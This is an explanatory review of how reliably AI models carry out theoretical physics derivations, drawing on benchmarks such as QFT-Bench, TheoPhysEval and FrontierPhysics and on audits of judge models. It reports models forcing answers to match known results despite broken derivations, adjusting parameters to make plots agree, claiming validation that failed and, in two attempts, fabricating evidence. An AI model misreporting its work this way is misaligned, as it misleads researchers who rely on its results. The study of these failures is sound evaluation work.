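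Seven mathematicians read the second version's proof, and five accepted it. According to Feng and colleagues, the seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None reported an error, and most found parts of two steps vague. One reader said the "shakiest part" of both versions' proofs was the extension of the smoothings from the vertices along the edges. The readers disagreed about whether a proof with this gap was publishable after minor revisions, the team's standard for a correct answer.

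Both positions are reasonable. The theorem is true and a specialist could probably complete the proof, so the gap resembles the routine omissions in many published papers. But the local part is an exercise in linear algebra, so most of the question is about joining the pieces, which the proof leaves vague. The evaluation also came from the team that built Aletheia, with help from experts, some of whom were affiliated with Google.

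### Twelve questions about unstated steps

Physics papers leave out some steps, including those that fit local calculations to a condition on the whole theory. Yu and colleagues tested whether models could supply such omitted steps. They wrote twelve questions about well-known statements in quantum field theory and string theory, and graded the answers on five levels. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without its thinking mode, giving ten sets of answers.

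| Level | What the answer has to do | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | State the conclusion correctly | 98% | 92–100% |
| 1 | Identify the key concepts | 87% | 50–100% |
| 2 | Connect them in a chain of reasoning | 76% | 42–100% |
| 3 | Supply the steps that experts leave out | 35% | 8–92% |
| 4 | Add wider context, as a bonus | 9% | 0–50% |

The averages are over the ten sets. Yu and colleagues describe the results on Levels 0 to 2 as near-saturated for all models, which overstates the Level 2 results. Performance drops sharply at Level 3, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, still succeeded on eleven of the twelve questions. GPT-5.2 succeeded on seven and Gemini 2.5 Flash on one.

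Four questions call for an explicit derivation within one framework, such as why a symmetry of string theory exchanges momentum with winding. The average score on these was 3.4 out of 5. Three questions combine several lines of derivation, and three depend on a global consistency condition. Both groups averaged 3.0. Two questions that depend on global consistency and also require the model to notice that the problem needs reframing had the lowest average, 2.15.

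One of those two is about an apparent contradiction. Physicists say that a symmetry with an anomaly does not survive in the quantum theory, but they also use anomalies of symmetries to relate quantum theories at high and low energies. These statements are compatible because "anomaly" has two meanings. One type of anomaly destroys the symmetry, while a 't Hooft anomaly leaves it intact and only prevents physicists from turning it into a gauge symmetry, the kind that comes with its own force.

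When Yu and colleagues added a hint to check whether "anomaly" meant the same thing in both statements, Qwen3.5's score rose from 0 to 4, while GPT-4.1's fell from 3 to 1. They conclude that models have the knowledge but fail to choose the right framing. But the hint nearly gives away the solution, so a higher score with it is weak evidence that a model could have found the distinction itself.

The test also has only twelve questions, so each is worth eight percentage points in the table. The hardest group contains just two, and some models' scores on those two differ between the paper's tables.

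### A question about odd and even levels

Another question concerns U(1) Chern–Simons theory, which describes particles in two-dimensional space and depends on a whole number $k$, the level. Each type of particle has a whole-number charge $n$ and a spin of $n^2/2k$. Moving a particle of charge $n$ once around a particle of charge $m$ multiplies the quantum state by

$$M_{n,m}=e^{2\pi i nm/k}.$$

A theory is bosonic if it can be defined on any oriented spacetime without a spin structure, the extra geometric data that fermions need. The problem is to explain why this theory can be bosonic only when $k$ is even.

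The particle of charge $k$ has a factor of $e^{2\pi i m}=1$ with every other particle, so no particle can detect it by circling around it. Physicists call such a particle transparent and count it as an ordinary local particle. Its spin is $k^2/2k=k/2$, so if $k$ is odd, it is an ordinary fermion and the theory needs a spin structure.

GPT-4.1 picked the charge-$k$ particle and calculated its spin correctly, but left out the fact that the particle is transparent. Yu and colleagues were right to deny the answer Level 3, because a half-integer spin alone doesn't rule out a bosonic theory. When $k=4$, for example, the theory is bosonic even though the particle of charge 2 has spin $4/8=1/2$. That particle isn't transparent, because moving it around a particle of charge 1 changes the sign of the state.

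Yu and colleagues present GPT-5.2's answer as an example of success at Level 3. It includes the criterion that GPT-4.1 left out, that a theory with a transparent fermion needs a spin structure, but identifies the transparent particle as the one with charge $(k+1)/2$. For $k=3$ this charge is 2, and the answer's own formula gives $M_{2,1}=e^{4\pi i/3}$, which is not 1, so the particle is not transparent. Its spin is 2/3, so it isn't a fermion either. The conclusion and the criterion are right, but the proof uses the wrong particle, and grading with a rubric designed to assess reasoning did not catch the error.

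### How QFT-Bench works

Liu and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. Their test, QFT-Bench, dates from October 2026 and contains 75 problems, from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. Eighteen concern supersymmetry, which pairs every type of particle with a partner of different spin, and fifteen concern conformal field theories, which look the same at every scale. The rest cover six core areas, including renormalization and electrodynamics. Liu and colleagues wrote some of the problems and substantially adapted others. They specified signs, normalizations and other conventions wherever a trial run revealed an ambiguity.

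The answer to every problem is a formula. A computer algebra program first compares the model's formula with the reference. If the program can't establish that they are equal, Claude Opus 5 decides, using the reference solution. The program alone confirmed 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and this second stage raised the score to 100%. A correct formula can take a form that the program doesn't recognize.

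GPT-6.1 Sol was the only model to solve all 75 problems. Of the twelve models above 95%, nine missed exactly one of the six renormalization problems. Two older Llama models had the lowest score, 41.3%. Newer models generally did better than older ones in the same family. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 85.3%, and Opus 5.5, from September, scored 98.7%.

Opus 5 also sorted the wrong answers into four categories. The table shows each category's share among the higher-scoring half of the models and among the rest.

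| Category | Example | Higher-scoring half | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual error | GPT-5.6 Luna uses a wrong rule for counting the lines in a Feynman diagram | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation error | GPT-5.6 Terra overlooks a field's normalization and doubles the square of the Higgs mass | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Strong-prior error | Kimi-K3 rescales its correct Noether charge to a familiar form | 23.4% | 13.4% |
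| Instruction following | Claude Sonnet 5 finds the correct vacuum states but does not put them in the required box | 31.5% | 20.8% |

The boundaries between kinds of error are not sharp. Luna counted each internal line of a vector particle once, although each line has two ends and each end joins a vertex. This could be called either a conceptual error or a counting mistake. In four dimensions, the measure of how badly a diagram diverges should rise by one with each extra vertex, but Luna's formula raises it by three. The better models most often fail by giving the answer in the wrong form or giving the wrong quantity, and sometimes, as with Sonnet 5, the physics is entirely right.

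### The reasoning audit

Liu and colleagues also asked whether the written derivation supported the result when the answer was correct. Opus 5 labeled each response as supported, unsupported, or having too little derivation to tell. An answer is unsupported if two errors cancel, if the model changes a sign merely to match a known result, or if it replaces a calculated value with one from the literature. Slips that the model notices and corrects don't count, nor do skipped steps that involve no contradiction.

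An average of 7.2% of correct answers were unsupported across the 39 models and three runs. The rate was roughly 20% to 40% for the Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models. Within a model family, the rate fell almost linearly as accuracy rose. The average therefore reflects older and smaller models more than the best ones of late 2026.

### A wrong matrix entry and a right determinant

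Liu and colleagues' first example comes from conformal field theory. In two dimensions, the symmetry of such a theory gives rise to operators $L_n$, one for each whole number $n$, which obey the Virasoro algebra

$$[L_m,L_n]=(m-n)L_{m+n}+\frac{c}{12}\,m(m^2-1)\,\delta_{m+n,0}.$$

The last term is present only when $m+n=0$, and the number $c$, the central charge, characterizes the theory. Start from a state $|h\rangle$ for which $L_0|h\rangle=h|h\rangle$ and every $L_n$ with positive $n$ gives zero. Operators with negative $n$ build new states from it. At the second level there are two, $L_{-2}|h\rangle$ and $L_{-1}^2|h\rangle$. The problem asks for the Kac determinant, which is the determinant of the matrix of their inner products:

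$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4h+\frac c2 & 6h\\[2pt] 6h & \langle h|L_1^2L_{-1}^2|h\rangle\end{pmatrix}.$$

To find the last entry, use $L_1L_{-1}=L_{-1}L_1+2L_0$. Applying $L_{-1}$ raises the value of $L_0$ from $h$ to $h+1$, so

$$L_1L_{-1}^2|h\rangle=\left[2h+2(h+1)\right]L_{-1}|h\rangle=(4h+2)\,L_{-1}|h\rangle .$$

A second $L_1$ contributes a factor $2h$, and the entry is $2h(4h+2)=8h^2+4h$.

Llama-4-Maverick instead derived $28h^2+8h$. But when it wrote down the matrix, it entered $4h(2h+1)$, which equals $8h^2+4h$, and remarked that it had simplified the inner product to this. The two expressions agree only for $h=0$ and $h=-1/5$, so no simplification leads from one to the other. With the correct entry, the determinant is

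$$2h\left(16h^2+2ch-10h+c\right),$$

and the model gave exactly this. At $h=c=1$ it equals $\tfrac92\cdot12-36=18$. The entry that the model had derived would give $\tfrac92\cdot36-36=126$.

The final formula also passes a physical test. The determinant vanishes when some combination of the two states has zero length, which happens only for special values of $h$. For $c=1/2$, which describes the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet at its critical temperature, the non-zero solutions are $h=1/2$ and $h=1/16$, both well known from that model. The entry $28h^2+8h$ would give no non-zero real solution. A physicist would be right to accept the formula after this test, but the test does not show whether the derivation is correct.

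### A central charge from "many references"

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in a problem about two anticommuting fields, $b$ and $c$, whose properties depend on a parameter $\lambda$. The problem asks for the theory's central charge, also written $c$, by multiplying the energy-momentum tensor by itself at two nearby points. Half the central charge is the coefficient of the most singular term. Opus 4.6 wrote this coefficient as

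$$\frac c2=-\left[-\lambda^2-(\lambda-1)^2+2\lambda(\lambda-1)\right].$$

The right side is $\left[\lambda-(\lambda-1)\right]^2=1$, so the expression implies $c=2$ for every $\lambda$. The next line refers to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gives

$$c=-12\lambda^2+12\lambda-2 ,$$

which is correct. No change of sign could have led there, because the two results differ in how they depend on $\lambda$, and they don't agree for any real $\lambda$. For $\lambda=2$ the correct value is $-26$, a famous number in string theory because 26 spacetime dimensions are needed to cancel it.

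### Recalled, or computed off the page?

Liu and colleagues suggest that such answers may come from memory. That is plausible in these two examples because both results are standard textbook formulas, although the test's designers had tried to adapt their problems so that models couldn't easily retrieve the answers. Opus 4.6 also appeals to references where it should calculate. If this explanation is right, the same reliance on a familiar result that spoiled Kimi-K3's Noether charge led to correct answers here, because the familiar result replaced a wrong calculation instead of a correct one.

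The text doesn't rule out other explanations. The correct matrix entry takes two lines to work out, so a model might compute it without writing it down. It might also have done the calculation properly in working that the response leaves out. A contradiction in the written derivation shows only that the displayed steps did not produce the answer.

Changing the problem would give better evidence. If the second state were $3L_{-1}^2|h\rangle$, the determinant would be nine times as large, or 162 at $h=c=1$. A model that repeated the textbook formula would answer 18. But a model could recall the formula and multiply it by nine, so one such variation would not settle the question. A series of problems with less familiar changes, whose results appear in no textbook, would be harder to answer correctly from memory.

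An answer can also be right by luck, without any recall. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. One question was how many eigenvalues of an equation, which represent particle masses in a theory with extra dimensions, lie below 14. One solution relied on the false claim that the non-zero eigenvalues come in exactly equal pairs, and counted zero and one such pair. The two eigenvalues it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both lie below 14, so the count of three was correct. With a limit of 11.8, the false claim would have led to a wrong answer.

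### What a judge model can establish

The share of unsupported answers depends heavily on how "unsupported" is defined. Of the 154 correct answers in Yeadon and colleagues' collection, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model repaired the false step or abandoned the attempt that contained it. In seven others the false step concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the result. Only two answers, about 1% of the 154, had a false step that undermined the main argument. Liu and colleagues' 7.2% is not directly comparable with either percentage because it averages over many weaker models and excludes errors that a model corrects.

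Judge models are also much better at checking answers than at checking derivations. When three experts in quantum field theory reviewed 60 responses from QFT-Bench, Opus 5 agreed with them on whether the answer was correct in 98% of cases, but on the reasoning in only 73%. It therefore disagreed with them about the reasoning in 16 of the 60 responses, a far higher rate than the 7.2% that the audit was meant to measure. The trend toward better-supported answers in stronger models is more credible than the 7.2% figure, because the trend is large and appears within several model families.

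Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

Giving a judge the correct answer helps it catch wrong answers but may not help it catch false steps. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. When a solution's final answer was wrong, knowing the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but a step was false, the share fell by 8 points, which is within the margin of error. QFT-Bench's audit covers only solutions with correct final answers, so its judge can only be looking for false steps. That judge does receive a full reference solution, which might help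 it more than an answer alone.

In a more direct test, Yeadon and colleagues had seven of the models judge solutions with wrong answers, and told them that those answers were known to be correct. The judges flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. Often a judge accepted a solution even though it had previously identified the exact faulty step. Judges can also be misled this way by accident, because 16 of the 99 questions that the researchers examined closely came with a faulty reference answer.

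Reference solutions can also make a judge too strict. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge model flagged 29 AI proofs as wrong, and two experts overturned three of those verdicts. In those three cases, the propositions concerned only square numbers, but the reference proofs also covered cubes, and the judge marked the AI proofs wrong for leaving cubes out.

Neither study counts a compatibility gap by itself toward its rate of flawed reasoning. Liu and colleagues' judge accepts skipped steps that involve no contradiction, and Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted proof as a false step. Under either rule, a proof that smoothed every vertex correctly and then asserted without proof that the pieces fit together could pass, if the assertion was true.

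## How often current AI systems still fail

An AI derivation may count as a failure because its final answer is wrong, because its reasoning does not support the answer, or because the work is not good enough to publish. The rates of these failures differ widely, so a low rate of one is weak evidence about the others.

Yeadon and colleagues tested models from early 2026 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions meant to be very hard for AI. About 35% of the solutions had a wrong answer, and another 10% had a right answer but at least one false step. Newer systems get far fewer answers wrong.

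### Fifty unpublished calculations

The most direct evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), which tested five agents on 50 problems from current research in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems, often by changing a calculation from one of their own papers so that the new answer wasn't publicly available. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The organizers asked for the hardest problems people could think of and kept those that agents could solve. None of the 50 is an important open question, and all can be solved with known techniques.

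One problem is to calculate the Page time of a black hole in four spacetime dimensions, which marks a turning point in how the hole's radiation carries information. A published paper does the calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically despite singularities at both ends of the range. A coauthor of the paper needed about a day. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both solved the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions.

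With web access, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33 per problem, and Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, each solved 46. The two failed on different problems, except for one that no agent solved. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 scored between 42% and 54%.

Each agent had only one run. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, and the differences between Astra and Opus could be due to chance.

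Web access also caused an error. In a problem about particles near a pair of vortices, Opus found the relevant paper and used the paper's starting conditions instead of those in the prompt. It solved the problem correctly when it could not search.

### Grading a derivation by one number

These scores cover only final answers. Chandra and colleagues had the agents evaluate their formulas for given inputs and graded the resulting numbers, to avoid disputes about whether two formulas are equivalent.

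One problem shows what this leaves out. It concerns a scattering amplitude whose angular part is a sum of standard polynomials $C_j(z)$ with coefficients $c_j$, where $z$ is the cosine of the scattering angle. The amplitude has to vanish when the particles bounce straight back, at $z=-1$. Since $C_j(-1)=(-1)^jC_j(1)$, and $C_j(1)$ equals 1, 4, 10 and 20 for the first four polynomials in seven dimensions, this requires

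$$c_0-4c_1+10c_2-20c_3=0 .$$

The problem gives $c_0=7$, $c_1=-2$ and $c_2=5$, so $c_3=65/20=3.25$. A similar relation fixes another coefficient, $\alpha=26/27$. The agent then reports

$$\Xi=108\,c_3+67\,\alpha\approx415.52 .$$

The prompt also asks for a one-page derivation and a symbolic check, but only $\Xi$ is graded. An agent that remembered the relation would get the same grade as one that derived it. All five agents solved this problem both with and without web access. Another prompt asks for an analytical proof about random walks, but the grade depends on three numbers.

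A correct answer that nobody could guess is still good evidence that most of the calculation behind it was right. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but they did not measure how often. The best available figures on unsound reasoning are therefore indirect. They are the near-zero rates from a judge model for several of the strongest systems on QFT-Bench, and Yeadon and colleagues' expert-checked results for older models.

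### The problem no agent solved

The problem that Astra missed shows a curve and asks for an autonomous differential equation, one that does not mention time explicitly, whose solution matches it. The equation may contain no derivative above first order and at most five terms, with round coefficients. The intended answer is

$$f'(t)=D^{1/5}f(t)-5\,D^{1/3}f(t)+500\,f(t-1)+550 ,$$

with $f=-1.1$ before time zero. The symbols $D^{1/5}$ and $D^{1/3}$ are fractional derivatives, which generalize the ordinary derivative to orders between zero and one and depend on the whole history of $f$ since time zero. The term $f(t-1)$ brings in the value one unit earlier. During the first unit of time, it contributes $500\times(-1.1)=-550$ and cancels the constant exactly.

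Most readers would not call this a differential equation, since it depends on the past as well as the present. Chandra and colleagues concede that the problem plays on the phrase "differential equation" and might seem unfair. They kept it because physicists sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions to explain data. They would have accepted any equation that fit the curve well. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the answer involved fractional derivatives and a delay, but did not search thoroughly enough to find the coefficients.

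### Errors in the experts' solutions

Astra at first scored nearly 90%. Kagan-Kans reports that the organizers then gave it the human-written solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. Its responses identified errors in the human solutions instead. The experts checked, found subtle mistakes, and after correcting them got the same answers as Astra. The rise from nearly 90% to 98% implies that about four or five of the 50 expert solutions had been wrong.

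This review covered only the problems on which Astra and the expert disagreed, so it would have missed any case where both made the same mistake. That is unlikely to happen by chance when the answer is a long decimal, but some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so their answers were not always independent of Astra's.

A much larger audit had found the same problem a month earlier (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*). Physicists re-examined six widely used tests and classified each apparent failure as a real error by the model, a correct answer that the grading program rejected, or a defective question or reference answer.

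On four of the tests, the reviewers looked at 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed in every attempt. Only 12 of the failures (5%) were due to errors by the model. In 95 cases the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program, for example, gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ as the tension in a rope because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form $\sqrt6\,P/18$. The other 143 questions were defective.

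One defective question comes from Humanity's Last Exam. Four stars appear to one observer at equal angles from each other. A second, moving observer sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° and star 3 at 135° from both. The question asks for $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the second observer's angle between stars $i$ and $j$. All observers agree on the ratio

$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})},$$

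which is 1 for the first observer because all the angles are equal. For the second observer, $1-\cos\theta_{12}=1$ and $1-\cos\theta_{23}=1+\sqrt2/2$, so the answer is $1/(1+\sqrt2/2)=2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The reference was $-\sqrt2$, which is impossible because $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative.

### The corrected scores

The table shows average scores before and after the corrections on the three tests that experts wrote from scratch. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced CritPt, a set of research-level problems from across physics.

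| Test | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

The CritPt result is more convincing than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty questions explain little of the change on CritPt, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the reviewers examined before they repaired any. The choice of problems can't explain the change either. If the model had failed all 14 problems the reviewers left out, its score on the full set would still have been about 66%, twice the published figure.

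Most of the difference must therefore come from how the answers were obtained and graded. The reviewers derived their own answers because the official CritPt answers are not public. For the same reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the official answers or the official grading program is at fault. The reviewers could also use AI tools, though they had to verify the results themselves. Anthropic separately had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%, according to Ansari and colleagues.

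On Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers checked only the 98 questions on which every attempt had failed, and removed 86 of them as defective. The model's original number of correct answers is already 82% of the 116 remaining questions, so the score rose because there were fewer questions. The higher score is justified only if the 86 verdicts are right, and some of them were close. Two reviewers read 84 of the 98 questions and disagreed on 24, including 13 where one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer settled these cases.

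Yeadon and colleagues found defects in about a quarter of the 99 questions they selected from the same source, counting 11 that they dropped as ill-posed or ambiguous. With this lower rate in place of Ansari and colleagues' 43%, the same rough calculation gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 63%. Its real score is probably between 63% and 79%, well above the published 47%.

### What the models still got wrong

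After the corrections, 462 questions remained across all six tests. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 45 of them in at least three of four attempts. Many of the mistakes are familiar kinds.

One question asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three Feynman diagrams. These factors count the ways to rearrange a diagram without changing it. In all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, giving $35/384$ instead of 192. Its answer fits a more usual question, because physicists divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor and so normally need the reciprocals.

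In another case, three of four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. A question about superconductivity explicitly allowed the limit in which electrons can't move between sites. A material can't superconduct in that limit, but all four attempts accepted a claim that the material always superconducts. The first error is a borrowed formula and the second is a hidden simplification. Both occurred in well-posed problems in the second half of 2026, although such errors had become uncommon. On every test except Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87% or higher after the corrections.

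### Fifty-six research projects

AI systems score much lower on tests of complete research projects. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collects 56 projects from 42 physicists, who did the original research themselves and spent an average of about 270 days on each project. An agent receives a short brief like one a senior physicist would give a new student, then has ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work, and deliver both numerical results and a paper.

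You et al. tested 22 models in 26 configurations, with three attempts at each project, or 168 attempts per configuration. An attempt passed only if every numerical test succeeded and the paper met every essential requirement that the physicist set. A second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the paper and the record of the work against those requirements. Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of its 168 attempts (27.4%). Astra passed 39 at its highest effort setting and 33 at the next one down.

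Opus's numerical results passed every test in 77 attempts, but in 31 of those the paper failed an essential requirement. Gemini 4 Argon's numerical results were acceptable in 53 attempts, but only 14 attempts passed overall. Grading only the numbers would have produced much higher scores.

The projects extend well beyond theory and include designing an ion trap, soldering circuit boards and measuring strain in railway axles. About 41% involve a derivation, while 71% involve data analysis. The 27.4% pass rate therefore describes physics research in general, not derivations in quantum field theory.

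Two projects are close to that subject because they study quantum field theories at a critical point. Astra passed one in all three attempts. It failed the other all three times because it set up one boundary condition wrongly at the start and later misidentified two of the states.

### Why Astra's attempts failed

The physicists who had contributed the projects read the records of Astra's 168 attempts at the lower effort setting, and a second group checked their reports. The automatic grading had marked 143 of these attempts as failed. An attempt can have several weaknesses, so the shares in the table overlap. The counts are calculated from the percentages and rounded.

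| Weakness | Share of the 143 | Attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficiently rigorous reasoning | 48% | about 69 | A program measures a signal precisely even when the data contain none |
| Missing expert intuition | 34% | about 49 | Risk scores for soldering ignore clearly dangerous settings |
| Poor use of the literature | 27% | about 39 | A paper on quantum cryptography omits key earlier work |
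| Not following instructions | 26% | about 37 | A paper on glass omits a comparison that the brief required |

The first example comes from cosmology. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and the agent had to write a program to measure this distance. Astra's program reported a precise value even for data without this pattern. The later steps, which used the distance to study dark energy, were correct. Testing the program on data without the pattern would have revealed the problem, and a specialist would have wanted that test before trusting any result.

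In all three attempts at a project on how kinked, ladder-shaped polymers scatter radiation, Astra kept an incorrect rule for a sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. The papers claimed that the method had passed validation, even though their appendices described the unresolved problem. Almost a year earlier, Matthew Schwartz had seen Claude Opus 4.5 adjust parameters to make plots agree.

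The most typical case in You et al. is circular self-verification, where an agent tests its result with a method that relies on the same wrong assumption. In one chemistry project, for instance, Astra checked its results with the model that had produced them. If the same wrong sign enters both a calculation and its check, the two agree, and repeating the check won't reveal the error.

Outright mistakes in physics were less common. They affected about one in six failures, judging by the labels for individual attempts. Only two attempts involved fabricated evidence, and the agent never tried to cheat the grading.

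The analysis also found nine attempts that should have passed. In eight the task was flawed, and in one the reviewing agent had made a mistake. Counting these nine raises Astra's total from 25 to 34, or 20.2%. You and colleagues then fixed the flawed tasks and repeated the affected runs, which gave the published figure of 33. About a quarter of Astra's successes had therefore been wrongly marked as failures. The pass rate was still near 20% after the corrections, whereas corrections on CritPt had nearly tripled the score.

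### How both results can be right

All five models in TheoPhysEval also took part in FrontierPhysics, so one can compare them directly.

| Model | TheoPhysEval, with web | TheoPhysEval, without web | FrontierPhysics, numbers correct | FrontierPhysics, full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 92% | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 92% | 45.8% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 62% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
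| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54% | 50% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 52% | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Length alone could produce such a gap. If a project has 64 steps, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time but never notices a mistake, the agent would complete the whole project correctly $0.98^{64}\approx27\%$ of the time.

The failures look more systematic than accumulated slips, which would depend partly on luck. If each attempt by Opus had an independent 27.4% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would succeed on 62% of the projects, but the actual figure is 45%. For Astra at its highest setting, the expected figure is 55% and the actual one is 30%. Part of this gap exists because some projects are harder than others, but an agent that fails a project once usually fails it again, as one would expect if it kept choosing the same unsuitable method.

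The tests also leave different decisions to the agent. A TheoPhysEval problem already specifies the system, the approximation and the quantity to calculate. Rewriting a problem to have a numerical answer sometimes fixed further choices. For example, one expert had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into photons inside a solid, and the graded version added a simple formula for how the solid responds to electric fields. In FrontierPhysics, the agent usually has to make such choices itself.

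### Is the problem nearly over?

The best argument that current AI systems are reliable comes from TheoPhysEval, where about four or five of the experts' 50 solutions were wrong, compared with one of Astra's. Astra's calculations were thus at least as reliable as the specialists', although the specialists may have taken less care than they would with a publication. Audits of older tests support this view, since most low scores rose sharply when someone checked the questions and the grading.

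FrontierPhysics scores are low but rising quickly. Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5% of its attempts, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 27.4%. Some of the remaining failures depend on judgments that other physicists might not share. In one project on layered materials, Astra's results passed every numerical test, but two of its three attempts failed because they used a symmetry argument that the project's author considered too specialized.

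It is also unclear how well people would do. The physicists' own papers met 96.2% of the requirements on average, but each physicist had written those requirements from their own project. A fairer comparison would give an independent physicist the same brief and the same ten hours.

The opposing argument is that errors now occur mainly in work that has no answer key. A hidden simplification or a substituted question is a mistake in deciding what to calculate. Whoever writes a well-posed problem has already made most of those decisions, so high scores on such problems are weak evidence that agents can make them well. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* points out that agents in theoretical physics also lack a reliable source of feedback. The work involves no experiments in its early stages and is seldom formal enough for software such as Lean to check, so an agent that settles on a wrong assumption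 may find nothing that contradicts it.

Physicists who work with agents describe similar limits. Chandra and colleagues say that when a problem proves too hard, current agents are poor at replacing it with a simpler one that is equally interesting, as good researchers often and openly do. They also say that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on details that people find dull. They can't quantify either impression. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and had not fully solved any by September 2026. That result is already dated, since Anthropic has reported that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems about black holes.

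The evidence supports the first view for calculations that someone else has set up, where the best systems no longer tend to fail. It supports the second for complete projects, because even the best configuration failed almost three-quarters of its attempts, and Astra's failures came more often from weak checks and poor judgment than from wrong physics. No study has yet measured how often the best systems produce unsound derivations when they have to choose the assumptions themselves. Suvrat Raju, who coordinated TheoPhysEval, told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. He said that one can keep asking agents about open research, but that this is "not an evaluation."

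## Proposed causes of the recurring errors

There are five common explanations for the errors: slips accumulate in long derivations, the physics literature omits steps, training rewards answers instead of reasoning, models favor familiar formulas over unfamiliar ones, and models accept a prompt's assumptions. The explanations based on rewards and on accepting assumptions have the best experimental support, though mostly from small or older models. The evidence for accumulated slips and familiar formulas is largely correlational. The explanation based on omitted steps is plausible but has the weakest support. The causes can also combine. For example, rewarding the final answer reinforces the use of a familiar formula whenever it happens to give the right result.

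### Slips that accumulate

Small error rates compound over a long derivation. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them are right with probability $p^n$. For a hundred steps, this is about 37% if $p=0.99$ and 90% if $p=0.999$.

Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards, in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. Gemini models wrote most of the problems, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-5 could also solve. The small model had to write its result as a short program, which a grader ran on several inputs. The table shows its accuracy on three sets of 80 problems before any further training.

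| Set | Average lines in the reference derivation | Actual accuracy | Accuracy predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35.8 | 39.4% | (used to find $p$) |
| Medium | 47.5 | 26.7% | 29% |
| Hard | 74.9 | 0.3% | 14% |

In the last column, each line counts as one step, and $p\approx0.974$ is chosen to match the Easy set. The formula fits the Medium set well but the Hard set badly. Hard problems contain 2.8 tasks on average and give little guidance, so their individual steps are probably harder too.

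Woodward and colleagues conclude that the length and complexity of a calculation matter more than how advanced the physics is. On the Easy set, the model succeeded in 48.7% of attempts at postgraduate topics but only 33.0% at advanced undergraduate ones. Length may also explain part of this result. The postgraduate solutions are about 660 characters shorter on average, as large a difference as the one between the Easy and Medium sets, although Woodward and colleagues describe solution length as essentially flat across these levels.

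The assumption that attempts are independent is weak here, as it was in FrontierPhysics. If every attempt at an Easy problem had a 39.4% chance of success, all five attempts would fail on about 8% of problems. In fact, all five failed on 34.5%. Differences in problem length explain part of the gap, but a model that repeats the same mistake would also produce this pattern.

Models also correct themselves. If a model repairs nine out of ten slips, its effective per-step accuracy $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and its success rate over a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. Woodward and colleagues counted phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake" in 8,000 solutions. The model corrected itself about 13 times in the average correct solution and 31 times in the average wrong one, so frequent correction is often a sign that the solution is wrong.

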